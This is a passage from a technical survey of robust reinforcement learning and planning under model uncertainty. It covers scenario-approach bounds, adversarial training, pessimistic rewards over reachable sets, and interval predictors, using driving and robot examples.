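How many expansions it takes to get that deep depends on how many plans are nearly as good as the best. The planner only ever expands a node at depth d if its robust value is within γᵈ/(1 − γ) of the best, since otherwise some other leaf would have a higher b-value. Suppose the share of nodes within ε of the best is at most cεᵝ at every large enough depth. The number of nodes worth expanding at depth d then grows like κᵈ, where κ = Kγᵝ lies between 1 and K. After n expansions the regret is of order

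n^(−log(1/γ)/log κ) if κ > 1,

and it falls exponentially in n if κ = 1.

With three actions and γ = 0.9, the bound halves with every 6.6 extra levels. Adding those levels takes about 1,400 times as many expansions in the least favourable case, κ = 3, and 3.3 times as many when κ = 1.2. The regret goes to zero in both cases, so with enough computation the planner finds the exact robust plan for the finite set.

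### Testing part of a continuous set

If Θ is continuous, the planner can only test a sample of it, and the lowest return in that sample is an upper bound on the worst-case value. The bound's looseness depends on how narrow the harmful region is. For example, if a plan causes a collision only for braking strengths in 2% of the plausible range, ten random tests have an 82% chance of missing that region, and a hundred have a 13% chance.

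Training on a fixed sample makes such misses more likely, because the search tends to select policies that fail between the tested models. Kim and Sreenath call these gaps blind spots and argue that relying on extreme samples instead can make a policy unstable or overly cautious.

A grid can turn test results into a lower bound if the return varies slowly. If it changes by at most L per unit of θ, and every θ in the set is within a distance h of a tested value, then

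V^r(π) ≥ (lowest tested return) − Lh.

But someone has to prove a value for L, and none exists if a tiny change in braking turns a near miss into a collision. Grids also grow quickly with the number of parameters, and ten values for each of six parameters require a million simulations.

### What random samples can guarantee

The *scenario approach* gives a guarantee that covers most models instead of all of them. It tests a finished policy on N models drawn independently from a probability distribution over Θ and records the lowest return, h. More than a fraction ε of models under this distribution can give a return below h only if all N draws missed them, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With N = 459 and ε = 0.01, this is just under 1%. So with 99% confidence, at most 1% of models give a return below h.

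*Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) stresses that there are two levels of probability. In the example, the 99% refers to the random draw of the test models, and the 1% to the model the car meets afterwards.

The guarantee gets weaker if the same samples are also used to choose the policy. For a problem with d decision variables, counting h as one of them, the probability that more than a fraction ε of models violate the solution is at most

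Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) gives this result as the tail of a Beta distribution. When d = 1, it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. A policy with nine adjustable parameters has d = 10 and needs about 1,900 samples for the same 99% and 1% levels.

For the general version, *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) requires independent samples from one distribution, constraints that are convex in the decision variables for each fixed model, and a sampled problem that always has a unique solution. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) also assumes non-degeneracy, which roughly means that keeping only the samples whose individual removal would change the solution leaves it unchanged.

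The return of a neural-network policy is not a concave function of its weights, so training one on sampled models doesn't meet the convexity condition. Testing a finished policy meets it, because h is then the only variable. A designer can therefore train by any method and draw fresh models for the test. About 917 test models are enough to choose among 100 finished policies with the same overall confidence.

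Even then, the bound doesn't cover the worst 1% of models, so it can hold even if a collision occurs for 0.5% of braking strengths. The 1% is also measured under the distribution that the designer chose to sample from, because an ambiguity set doesn't come with one. If real drivers brake in the dangerous way more often than the sampled ones, the true failure rate may be much higher.

### Training on the average model

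Many roboticists train on randomly varied simulators and maximise the average return, which is called *domain randomisation*. An average over models in the set is at least as high as the minimum, so this objective is also an upper bound on the worst-case value. *ADARL* uses this approach to avoid searching for the worst model. In its theory, the dynamics are sampled uniformly from a Wasserstein ball. In its experiments with simulated robots, body dimensions, gravity or wind change from episode to episode. For the four-legged Ant robot, gravity ranges from one to two times its normal value.

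AdaRL adds a limit on the policy's complexity to make it less likely to overfit to particular dynamics. It inserts a narrow layer between the layers of the policy network to cap the *rank* of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the matrix can use. Every 700,000 to 1 million training steps, it computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes, and keeps only the largest ones, up to 98% of their sum.

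AdaRL's average return is 3,992 on the two-legged Walker task and 5,429 on Humanoid, while RNAC, which estimates worst-case values from sampled next states, gets 1,907 and 2,351. These scores come from a single nominal simulator, so they don't measure performance under the worst dynamics. Part of the difference may come from the learning algorithms, since AdaRL uses soft actor-critic and RNAC uses PPO. In tests with altered torso and foot lengths, AdaRL beat the strongest of its other competitors in most cases, but nobody searched for the lengths that would lower its return most.

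### Training against an adversary

*Adversarial training* searches for bad models while the policy is still learning. It treats max over π of min over θ of R(π, θ) as a game between two learners. The policy takes steps to raise its return against the current adversary, and the adversary takes steps to lower the current policy's return.

In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a second neural network, the adversary, applies forces of limited size to the simulated robot. Because the adversary can choose new forces at every step, it approximates a worst case that changes over time. M2TD3, a max-min actor-critic method that Takumi Tanabe and colleagues published in 2022, instead searches for the worst value of a fixed physical parameter. The network that estimates returns takes this parameter as an input, so the adversary can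 follow the network's gradient towards parameter values with lower estimated returns.

The policy and the adversary may never converge. In the overtaking example, when the policy passes on the right, the adversary learns to pull over to the right. The policy then learns to pass on the left, the adversary switches sides, and the cycle repeats. Holding back is the robust choice and earns 1.33, more than the 1.25 average from passing on a random side. But against either model alone, passing on the free side earns 1.7, so a policy that trains only against the latest adversary may never learn to hold back.

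In Kim and Sreenath's robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), the adversary reweights a set of K simulators that have different physical parameters. RAPO also applies the KL formula of the previous section at each transition. Simulator k gets a weight proportional to ρₖ exp(−βhₖ), where ρₖ is its initial weight and hₖ is the average value of the states it leads to. A limit on the KL divergence from the initial weights determines β.

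Suppose nine of ten equally weighted simulators have a score of 8 and one has a score of 2. With β = 0.3, the weight of the bad simulator rises from 10% to about 40%, and the average score falls from 7.4 to 5.6, still well above the worst score of 2. The per-transition adversary lowers the value further, possibly below the worst case for a fixed parameter, so RAPO's objective can overestimate or underestimate that worst case. Kim and Sreenath show that the error from using K simulators shrinks like 1/√K, but they measure this error against the same weighted objective over a continuous family, not against the family's worst member.

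In the hardest test, a quadrotor carries a load, hung from a flexible cable, along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The shifted test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, and doubled the range of the random forces.

| Method | Crashes, shifted test | Error, shifted test (cm) | Error, training range (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
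| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt, trained on the worst outcomes | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO, no robust training | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, so if anything they understate RAPO's advantage. But the crash rates come from only 20 episodes, and by the calculation used for the scenario approach, 20 successes show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. (There is also a reporting problem, since neither 12% nor 16% is a whole number of episodes out of 20.)

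RAPO was also the most robust method on the Walker task when the mass, inertia, friction or motor strength was outside the training range. But those tests changed one quantity at a time, and the worst case may come from changing several at once.

### When a gradient search finds the worst model

An adversary that follows gradients has to know how the outcome changes with the model's parameters. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, work this out for systems that evolve in continuous time:

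dx/dt = f_ξ(t, x, u) = f̄(t, x, u) + g_ξ(t, x, u).

Here x is the state, u is the action, f̄ is the nominal dynamics and g_ξ is an unknown correction, in their experiments a neural network whose weights ξ are bounded. They minimise a cost J instead of maximising a return, so their adversary tries to raise J. For a deterministic system its gradient is

∇J = E[ ∫ p(t)ᵀ ∇f_ξ dt ],

where both gradients are taken with respect to ξ. The vector p(t) measures how much the remaining cost would rise if something nudged the state at time t. The algorithm simulates the system forwards to get the states and then solves for p backwards from the end. Multiplying p by the push that a change in ξ gives the state, and adding this up over time, yields the gradient. After each step the algorithm projects ξ back into the allowed set.

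The adversary provably approaches the worst model if J satisfies a modified *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*:

½‖h(ξ)‖² ≥ μ [J(ξ*) − J(ξ)],

where ξ* is the worst model, μ is positive, and h is the projected step divided by its step size η. This means that the search can't stall while the cost is still below its maximum. If η is small enough for the curvature of J, each step multiplies the remaining gap by at most 1 − ημ. With ημ = 0.05, 90 steps reduce the gap to 1% of its initial size. The theorem even allows μ to be zero or negative at some steps, as long as the sum of the ημ terms grows in proportion to the number of steps.

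Veeravalli and colleagues prove the condition for an adversary that sets the transition probabilities directly, under further assumptions, including that the gradient never comes close to zero inside the set. The condition remains an assumption for a neural network or a shared physical parameter, and it can easily fail there.

In the junction example, slowing down returns 7 if the other driver brakes as early as possible and 6 if they brake as late as possible. Suppose the return rises to 7.3 for slightly later braking before it falls to 6. A search that starts near early braking moves downhill to the edge of the set, where the return is 7, and stops because the projected step is zero. It misses the worse model, in which the other driver brakes as late as possible.

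The 7 is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case value because the search found it at a model in Θ, but it is too high by 1. The error can matter more in training, because the policy then improves against drivers who brake early while its return against late braking may stay the same or fall. Starting the search from several points and keeping the lowest result tightens the bound but does not make it a certificate.

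In theory, the inner loop of the algorithm runs until the adversary is within a set tolerance of the maximum. Nobody can check this without knowing the maximum, so the experiments use a limited number of updates. In a control task with an untrained policy, an adversary without gradients reached 82% of the cost that the gradient adversary reached in 100 iterations. Two ways of computing the gradient gave the same cost, but both compute the same derivative, so they may have stopped at the same point without reaching the maximum. In preliminary tests, Veeravalli and colleagues trained separate adversaries for finer time steps. Some did less damage than the worst of a set of randomly sampled models, which the team attributes to too few iterations.

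Different searches can also rank policies differently. Among the policies from alternating training, the one trained with an adversary and the forward-computed ("pathwise") gradient did best against the gradient adversary. On 50 random models, however, it had higher costs than its non-robust counterpart, with an average of 0.120 compared with 0.094 and a maximum of 0.465 compared with 0.353. The difference in maximum cost may be due to chance, since there were five runs and the standard errors were around 0.1. Each search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost, so neither ranking is certain.

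A variant trains 25 policies against 25 adversaries at once, with every policy facing every adversary. Its best policy had an adversarial test cost of about 0.20, lower than any policy from the alternating method. The comparison favours the variant, because the best of its 25 policies was chosen using the same test that scored it. On a system of oscillators with 200 state variables, robust training improved average test performance three- to fourfold, apart from one outlying run.

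### Bracketing the true worst case

A search that ends at a model in Θ gives an upper bound U on the worst-case value, and an enclosure of the reachable states gives a lower bound V̂^r. For the same policy and the same set,

V̂^r(π) ≤ V^r(π) ≤ U(π).

The enclosure is too pessimistic by at most U − V̂^r, and the search missed the worst case by at most the same amount. The example below combines the lower bounds from the first section with invented search results.

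| Plan | Certified lower bound | Lowest return found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross at full speed | 1 | 1.9 |
| Slow down, then cross | 4 | 6.3 |
| Stop and wait | 4.8 | 5.1 |

Crossing at full speed can be ruled out, because its worst case is at most 1.9 and the other two plans guarantee at least 4. The brackets for those two, slowing down and stopping, overlap, so they don't determine which is better. Narrower ranges usually give tighter enclosures, so one remedy is to split the range of braking strengths into pieces, compute an enclosure for each and take the lowest of the lower bounds. If this raises the lower bound for slowing down from 4 to 5.2, slowing down provably has a better worst case than stopping, whose worst case is at most 5.1. Leurent and colleagues similarly suggest combining their tree planner with interval bounds when the ambiguity set consists of several separate ranges.

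Both bounds must refer to the same worst case. An adversary that changes the parameter at every step may push the return below V^r for a fixed parameter, so that return can't serve as U. If a simulation stops after 20 steps, U must include the most that later rewards could add, about 1.2 with γ = 0.9. If outcomes are random, U needs a margin for sampling error.

A bracket can also bound how far a chosen plan is from the best one. The b-value at the root of the robust tree is at least as high as the best robust value over the sampled models, which is at least as high as the best robust value over all of Θ. If this b-value is 6.5 and the car chooses to stop, with a certified return of 4.8, then no other plan can have a worst case more than 1.7 better.

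## Pessimistic rewards over reachable sets

A search through a continuous range of models can miss the worst one, so it may overestimate the worst-case return. To get a lower bound, Leurent and colleagues compute the set of states the system could be in at each moment and assume the lowest reward in that set.

### The reachable set and its box

Let T_θ be the dynamics with parameters θ, so that the next state is T_θ(s, a). The *reachable set* at time t, for a policy π and a starting state s₀, contains every state that some θ can produce:

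S(t) = { s_t : for some θ in Θ, s_{k+1} = T_θ(s_k, π(s_k)) for k = 0, …, t − 1 }.

The same θ applies at every step. The set also depends on the policy, since other drivers react to what our car does, so Leurent and colleagues recompute it for each policy they evaluate. This is a *forward* reachable set, computed from the present onward. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) contrasts forward sets with *backward* reachable sets, which identify the states from which safety is guaranteed. The surrogate needs a forward set because it evaluates one plan from one starting state.

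A hypothetical robot starts at (0, 0). Its wheels are slightly the wrong size, so each metre it tries to drive becomes θ metres, with θ between 0.8 and 1.2. If it tries to move one metre in x and one in y, it ends up at (θ, θ), so the reachable set is the diagonal line segment from (0.8, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.2).

With nonlinear dynamics, the reachable set can have a complicated shape. Its *interval hull*, written □S(t), is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it. The minimum and maximum of each state variable define the box, so n variables need only 2n numbers. For the robot, the hull is a square with sides of 0.4 metres. It includes the corner (1.2, 0.8), which the robot cannot reach for any θ. Even the exact hull is usually too hard to compute, so practical methods use a larger box. The argument below works for any box that contains the reachable set.

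### The surrogate and why it is a lower bound

The *pessimistic reward* at time t is the lowest reward anywhere in the box. The 2019 surrogate adds up these rewards, with discounting, over a finite horizon H:

V̂^r(π) = Σ γᵗ · min over s in □S(t) of r(s, π(s)), summed over t = 0, …, H.

To prove that this is a lower bound, take any θ in Θ and follow the trajectory s₀, s₁, … that it produces. If rewards are never negative, dropping those after time H cannot raise the total:

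R(π, θ) = Σ γᵗ r(s_t, π(s_t)) over all t ≥ 0 ≥ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, π(s_t)) over t ≤ H.

Each s_t lies in S(t) and therefore in □S(t), so its reward is at least the lowest reward in the box. Replacing every reward by that minimum gives R(π, θ) ≥ V̂^r(π). The right-hand side does not depend on θ, so the inequality also holds for the θ with the lowest return, which means V^r(π) ≥ V̂^r(π).

The proof doesn't require the reward to be smooth, convex or even continuous. Leurent and colleagues stress this in a talk on their 2020 paper, because a reward that drops to 0 on collision is discontinuous.

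The pessimistic reward requires the box to contain every reachable state. Leurent and colleagues point out that a box drawn around sampled trajectories may miss some. If someone tests the robot only at θ = 0.9 and θ = 1.1, the sampled square runs from 0.9 to 1.1 in each direction. A robot with θ = 1.2 is outside the square after one step, and its reward there may be lower than any reward inside.

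The bound holds for the real robot only if its true parameters also lie in Θ. If the wheels have worn down so far that θ is 0.7, the real robot may do worse than both V̂^r and V^r.

The argument extends to random disturbances if they are bounded. In the 2020 version, a disturbance within known limits can push the system at every moment, and the box covers every allowed disturbance as well as every θ. The bound then holds for each possible run, and therefore for the average. If the disturbance is unbounded, as with normally distributed noise, the only box guaranteed to contain the state could be the whole space.

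### Negative rewards after the horizon

The first step of the proof fails if rewards can be negative after time H. Suppose a car receives a reward of 0.5 per step while it drives down a dead-end road, and −1 per step from time 21 on because it is stuck. With γ = 0.9, H = 20 and no uncertainty, the surrogate is 4.45. The true return is 3.36, because the later penalties add up to −0.9²¹/0.1, or about −1.09.

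If no reward is below −m, subtracting mγ^(H+1)/(1 − γ) restores the bound. With m = 1, this correction is 1.09, which equals the loss in the example. Negative rewards before the cut need no correction because the sum already includes them.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) computes the same kind of sum for neural-network policies and calls it "verified performance". The reward is minus the weighted distance from a target state, so it is never positive. The sum can therefore bound the reward collected up to the end of the horizon, but not the return of a system that keeps running.

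### What becomes computable and what stays hard

In the exact problem, θ affects the return through a long chain of nonlinear steps, and the minimisation has to account for all of them together. The surrogate computes a box for each time and finds the lowest reward in each box, a minimisation in which θ no longer appears. With a horizon of 20, there are 21 separate minimisations.

Each of these can still be hard. Even for a quadratic reward, finding the minimum over a box is NP-hard in general. The method is practical because many useful rewards have a simple form. If the reward depends only on speed and rises with it, the minimum is at the lowest speed in the box. In one of their 2020 experiments, Leurent and colleagues steer a simulated object to a goal past obstacles, with the reward

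R(s) = 0 in a collision, and 1/(1 + distance to the goal) otherwise.

If the box overlaps an obstacle, its pessimistic reward is 0. Otherwise, it is the reward at the corner farthest from the goal, which a program finds by choosing, for each coordinate, the end of the range farther from the goal.

The distance reward of Wendl and colleagues also has a closed form for a box. With centre c, half-widths h, non-negative weights w and target s*, the lowest reward is

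−Σ wᵢ(|cᵢ − sᵢ*| + hᵢ).

For *zonotopes*, sets that can have slanted sides, they use a similar formula but replace Σ wᵢhᵢ with half the range of Σ wᵢsᵢ over the set. The two are equal for a box, but in a slanted set, opposite changes in two variables can cancel in the sum. For example, if the set contains the points (b, −b) with b between −1 and 1, the target is (0, 0) and both weights are 1, then the farthest points have a reward of −2, but the formula as printed gives 0, which is too high for a lower bound. Drawing a box around the zonotope first and using that in the formula would avoid the problem.

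With a neural-network policy, the action π(s) also varies across the box, and the reward may depend on it. Computing the exact set of actions is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so Wendl and colleagues also enclose the actions in a larger set. This can only lower the bound further, and the certificate remains valid for any number at or below the true minimum over the box. A numerical search that gets stuck at a local minimum returns a number above the true minimum, which invalidates the certificate.

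### Two steps past an obstacle

The robot with the uncertain wheels now has a goal at (2, 2) and the reward from the obstacle task, with γ = 0.9, and the run ends after two steps. An obstacle covers the rectangle with x from 2.2 to 2.5 and y from 1.5 to 1.8. In the direct plan, the robot tries to move by (1, 1) twice. In the wide plan, it tries to move by (0, 1) and then (1, 1), which keeps it well to the left of the obstacle but leaves it about a metre short of the goal. Both plans get a reward of 0.261 at the start.

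| | Direct plan | Wide plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box after step 1 | x and y from 0.8 to 1.2 | x = 0, y from 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Pessimistic reward | 0.371 | 0.300 |
| Box after step 2 | x and y from 1.6 to 2.4 | x from 0.8 to 1.2, y from 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Pessimistic reward | 0 | 0.442 |
| Surrogate V̂^r | 0.595 | 0.889 |
| Worst case V^r | 1.112 | 0.889 |

For the direct plan, the second box overlaps the obstacle in its lower right corner, so the pessimistic reward is 0. But the robot always stays on the diagonal x = y, and the obstacle lies entirely to the right of that line, so no θ leads to a collision. The true worst case is 1.112, at θ = 0.8. The surrogate planner picks the wide plan and gives up 0.22 of guaranteed return.

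Splitting the range of θ, as in the bracketing example of the previous section, fixes this. For θ from 0.8 to 1, the second box runs from 1.6 to 2 in both directions. For θ from 1 to 1.2, it runs from 2 to 2.4. Neither box touches the obstacle, and the lower of the two surrogates is 1.112, the exact worst case. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the same remedy for checking neural networks, where a verifier keeps splitting the input region until it reaches a definite answer. They warn that the number of checks can grow exponentially. For example, halving the range of each of ten parameters gives 1,024 pieces.

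### Why the planner has to remember the whole plan

The pessimistic reward depends on the box, and therefore on every action since the plan began, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that, under the estimated model, two plans bring a car to the same point at the same speed, one over dry asphalt and the other over gravel with uncertain grip. Both boxes are centred on that point, but the first is 1 metre long and the second is 6 metres long. An obstacle 2 metres ahead is outside the first box but inside the second, so the second plan gets a pessimistic reward of 0 even though both plans reach the same estimated state.

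Dynamic programming stores one value per state, and here no single value would be right for both plans. Leurent (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving*, describes the surrogate as a modified reward function that is non-Markovian because its worst case covers the whole past trajectory. Messerer (2025), in *Robust Dynamic Optimization*, likewise lists control with set-valued trajectories and robust dynamic programming as separate perspectives.

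The box itself could serve as the state if the method computes each new box from the previous box and the action alone, as some interval methods do. This would not work for exact interval hulls, because two reachable sets can have the same hull now and different hulls one step later. Using the box as the state also doubles the number of variables. At four state variables per vehicle, a junction with the controlled car and five others has 24, so a box has 48 bounds, and a table with ten values for each bound would need 10⁴⁸ entries.

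Leurent and colleagues therefore search over whole policies or plans. Their 2019 algorithm computes the surrogate for each candidate policy, uses a policy-search method to propose new candidates near the good ones, and finally returns the policy with the highest surrogate. Because the surrogate is hard to differentiate, they recommend evolutionary strategies, which need only the candidates' scores. In the robot example, the pessimistic reward is 0 wherever the box overlaps the obstacle, so a small change of plan that leaves some overlap keeps that reward at 0 and doesn't indicate which direction is better.

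The 2020 version uses the optimistic tree planner from the previous section, with one box at each node instead of a state for each model. That planner requires deterministic rewards. The pessimistic rewards meet this requirement even if the real system is not deterministic, because the starting state and the actions fully determine the boxes and their rewards. The experiments allow 100 node expansions per decision. With three actions, covering every five-step plan would take 121 expansions, so it matters that the planner expands promising plans first.

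With more computation, the planner approaches the best surrogate value, not the best worst-case value. If it stops early, its plan may be worse, but the lower bound for that plan is still valid.

### Reading the boxes as a safety certificate

If none of a plan's boxes touches an obstacle, no model in Θ leads to a collision at the times the boxes cover. Leurent and colleagues draw the same conclusion for any "bad event" that the surrogate rules out. The converse does not hold, since the direct plan above is safe for every θ even though one of its boxes touches an obstacle. If a box lies entirely inside an obstacle, a collision is certain, because the box contains at least one reachable state and all of its states are collisions. If a box only partly overlaps an obstacle, a collision may or may not be possible.

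A high surrogate value is not enough for this certificate. In the obstacle task, the reward is 0 only during the collision itself, so a box that touches an obstacle at step 5 and clears it at step 6 lowers the surrogate value by at most 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A planner might accept that reduction for a faster route. The designer can reject any plan whose boxes touch an obstacle, or add a state variable that records a crash and sets all later rewards to 0. With the second option, a single touch at step 5 can lower the surrogate value by up to 5.9.

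The boxes also have to cover the time between steps. A car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in half a second, so boxes computed only at half-second marks could miss a narrow obstacle in its path. The reachability tool that Wendl and colleagues use avoids this by enclosing all states over whole time intervals.

A plan can be clear of obstacles up to the horizon and still end with the car travelling too fast to stop before a wall. Replanning after each step doesn't necessarily help, because by then every available plan may lead to a collision. Leurent handles this in a simulated lane-keeping task by requiring the whole box to enter a *terminal region* around the lane centre within 3 seconds. From then on, a simple feedback controller keeps the car within its limits. He notes that many other tasks, including obstacle avoidance, have no such natural resting state. A planner can instead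 require every plan to end with the car stopped in a clear spot. This guarantees that the car won't drive into anything, but another driver may still hit it.

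## Computing intervals that contain every reachable state

The pessimistic reward is a lower bound only if each box contains every reachable state. For many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether a given state is reachable (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). The simplest way to compute a box that contains all the reachable states instead is to use an *interval predictor*, a pair of equations for a lower and an upper bound on each state variable. A computer can simulate it like an ordinary system with twice as many variables.

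Leurent, Efimov and colleagues (2019), in *Interval Prediction for Continuous-Time Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, study systems of the form

ẋ = A(θ)x + d.

Here x is the state and ẋ is its rate of change. The matrix A depends on unknown parameters θ, which may vary over time. The term d contains all inputs and disturbances, which stay between known limits d_min and d_max.

### Interval arithmetic and the direct predictor

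For any number z, let z⁺ = max(z, 0) and z⁻ = max(−z, 0), so that z = z⁺ − z⁻. For vectors and matrices, the same definitions apply to each entry. If x lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and A is known, then

A⁺L − A⁻U ≤ Ax ≤ A⁺U − A⁻L.

The left side multiplies positive entries of A by the lowest values of x and negative entries by the highest. For example, if x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between 3 and 4, then x₁ − 2x₂ is between −8 and −5.

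If A is also uncertain, with entries between those of A_min and A_max, the rule becomes

A_min⁺L⁺ − A_max⁺L⁻ − A_min⁻U⁺ + A_max⁻U⁻ ≤ Ax ≤ A_max⁺U⁺ − A_min⁺U⁻ − A_max⁻L⁺ + A_min⁻L⁻.

The formula always gives valid bounds, but they are loose when an entry of A and the matching entry of x can each be positive or negative. If a is between −1 and 2 and x is between −3 and 4, their product ranges from −6 to 8, but the formula gives −10 to 11.

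The *direct predictor* uses these two bounds as rates of change. L̇ is the left side plus d_min, and U̇ is the right side plus d_max. While a trajectory is inside the box, its rate of change is between L̇ and U̇, so it can't leave.

### A stable system with exploding bounds

Leurent and colleagues test the direct predictor on a single variable,

ẋ = −θx + d,

with θ between 0.5 and 1.5, x(0) between 1.0 and 1.1, and d between −0.1 and 0.1. Every trajectory is bounded, because the pull towards zero has strength at least 0.5 and the disturbance is at most 0.1. The highest possible value at time t is 0.2 + 0.9e^(−0.5t), and in the long run x stays within [−0.2, 0.2].

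While both bounds are positive, the direct predictor gives

L̇ = −1.5U − 0.1 and U̇ = −0.5L + 0.1.

L falls to zero at about t = 0.61, when U is still about 1.01. From then on the interval contains zero, and the equations change to

L̇ = −1.5U − 0.1 and U̇ = −1.5L + 0.1.

Subtracting the equation for L from the equation for U gives Ẇ = 1.5W + 0.2 for the width W = U − L, so the width grows roughly like e^(1.5t) and doubles about every 0.46 time units. By t = 5 the predicted interval is about [−416, 416], although no trajectory can be above 0.27.

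The direct predictor's interval grows too wide because it treats the same x as being at both the bottom and the top of the interval. Only a trajectory at L can cross L, and its rate of change there is −θL + d. The predictor instead uses the lowest value of −θx anywhere in the box, which occurs at x = U. The interval can widen this way even when the dynamics are known exactly. With θ = 1 and no disturbance, the equations are L̇ = −U and U̇ = −L, and an initial width of 0.1 grows to 14.8 by t = 5, while the true width shrinks to 0.0007.

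The error compounds through the *wrapping effect*, because each step starts from the already enlarged box and treats all of it as reachable. Suppose two variables rotate around zero and start anywhere in a square. The reachable set remains a square of the same size, but when it is tilted, an upright box must be larger to contain it. If a program draws a new upright box after every 45 degrees, the side grows by a factor of √2 each time and by a factor of 16 over a full turn. Smaller steps increase the growth, and as the step size approaches zero, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

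An earlier driving planner by Leurent and coauthors used the direct predictor. It had to split the ranges of parameters and states into many pieces, which took a lot of computation and only delayed the divergence.

### The improved predictor

The 2019 method avoids most of this loss by applying interval arithmetic only to the uncertain part of A. It assumes that every A(θ) lies in a *polytope*, here the set of all weighted averages of finitely many corner matrices:

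A(θ) = A₀ + Σ λᵢ(θ) ΔAᵢ, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

A₀ is called the centre, though it need not be in the middle. With ΔA₊ = Σ ΔAᵢ⁺ and ΔA₋ = Σ ΔAᵢ⁻, the new bounds follow

L̇ = A₀L − ΔA₊L⁻ − ΔA₋U⁺ + d_min,
U̇ = A₀U + ΔA₊U⁺ + ΔA₋L⁻ + d_max.

The centre now multiplies L in the equation for L and U in the equation for U, so this part keeps its correlation.

To see why the box still contains every trajectory, let e = x − L. Subtracting the equation for L from the true dynamics gives

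ė = A₀e + r, with r = Σ λᵢΔAᵢx + ΔA₊L⁻ + ΔA₋U⁺ + (d − d_min).

While x is in the box, x⁻ ≤ L⁻ and x⁺ ≤ U⁺. The weights λᵢ are at most 1, so the first term of r is at least −ΔA₊L⁻ − ΔA₋U⁺, and r cannot be negative. Suppose that one component of e falls to zero while the others are nonnegative. Its own contribution to the corresponding component of A₀e is then zero. If the off-diagonal entries of A₀ are nonnegative, the contributions of the other components are nonnegative too. So no component of e can become negative, and the same argument applies to U − x.

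A matrix is *Metzler* if all its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative. If A₀ is not Metzler, a change of coordinates x = Sz may help, because the dynamics of z have the centre S⁻¹A₀S, which may be Metzler. When A₀ has a full set of real eigenvectors, using them as the columns of S makes S⁻¹A₀S diagonal and therefore Metzler. The program then predicts a box for z and converts it to a box for x with the rule for a known matrix.

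Such coordinates don't always exist. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Interval Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, write that they exist whenever A₀ is diagonalisable, but this is guaranteed only if the eigenvalues are also real. A two-by-two Metzler matrix always has real eigenvalues, and changing coordinates does not alter eigenvalues, so the rotating system above, whose eigenvalues are not real, has no suitable coordinates. For such systems, the paper recommends the direct predictor as a last resort.

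In the example with one variable, any A₀ is Metzler. Leurent and colleagues choose A₀ = −1.5, which gives ΔA₊ = 1 and ΔA₋ = 0. Once L is negative and U is positive, the equations are

L̇ = −0.5L − 0.1 and U̇ = −0.5U + 0.1,

and the bounds settle at −0.2 and 0.2, the true limits.

| Time | Exact range, fixed θ | Improved predictor | Direct predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 to 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.75 | −0.68 to 1.24 |
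| 2 | −0.01 to 0.53 | −0.01 to 0.53 | −4.5 to 4.6 |
| 5 | −0.11 to 0.27 | −0.16 to 0.27 | −416 to 416 |

The small difference at time 5 comes from letting θ vary, because no fixed θ can both bring the state quickly to zero and let the disturbance push it as far below zero. On the lowest trajectory, θ is 1.5 until the state reaches zero and 0.5 afterwards.

The result depends heavily on the choice of centre. With the midpoint, A₀ = −1, both ΔA₊ and ΔA₋ are 0.5, and once the interval contains zero its width grows by 0.2 per time unit forever. This matters because the 2020 papers put the estimated model in the middle of the polytope. For θ between 1 and 2 and disturbances of up to 0.05, the range they use to compare the two predictors, the intervals from a midpoint centre stay bounded but settle at ±0.1 instead of the true ±0.05. In one dimension, the midpoint keeps the intervals bounded if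 the half-width of the range of θ is less than half its midpoint, which holds once the data have narrowed the range enough.

The sums in ΔA₊ and ΔA₋ are also larger than necessary. If d parameters each have a range, the polytope has 2ᵈ corners, and each parameter is at its upper end in half of them. When the parameters affect different entries of A, each one's deviation therefore appears in the sum 2ᵈ⁻¹ times, or 16 times for five parameters. The proof still holds if the sum is replaced by the largest value of each entry over the corners, and each deviation is then included only once.

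### What the stability conditions certify

The improved predictor's bounds contain every trajectory, even if they grow large. To check whether the bounds stay small, Leurent and colleagues look for a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of size that decreases whenever the bounds are large compared with the disturbances. They use a weighted sum of the squares of all entries of L and U, with separate weights for positive and negative values. In the scalar example, L² + U² works because each term shrinks whenever its bound is outside [−0.2, 0.2].

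For larger systems, a solver can efficiently search for weights that satisfy *linear matrix inequalities*. These require certain matrices, whose entries depend linearly on the weights, to have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. If the solver finds such weights, the predictor is *input-to-state stable*, meaning that the effect of the initial uncertainty dies out and the bounds end up in a range whose size depends only on the disturbances.

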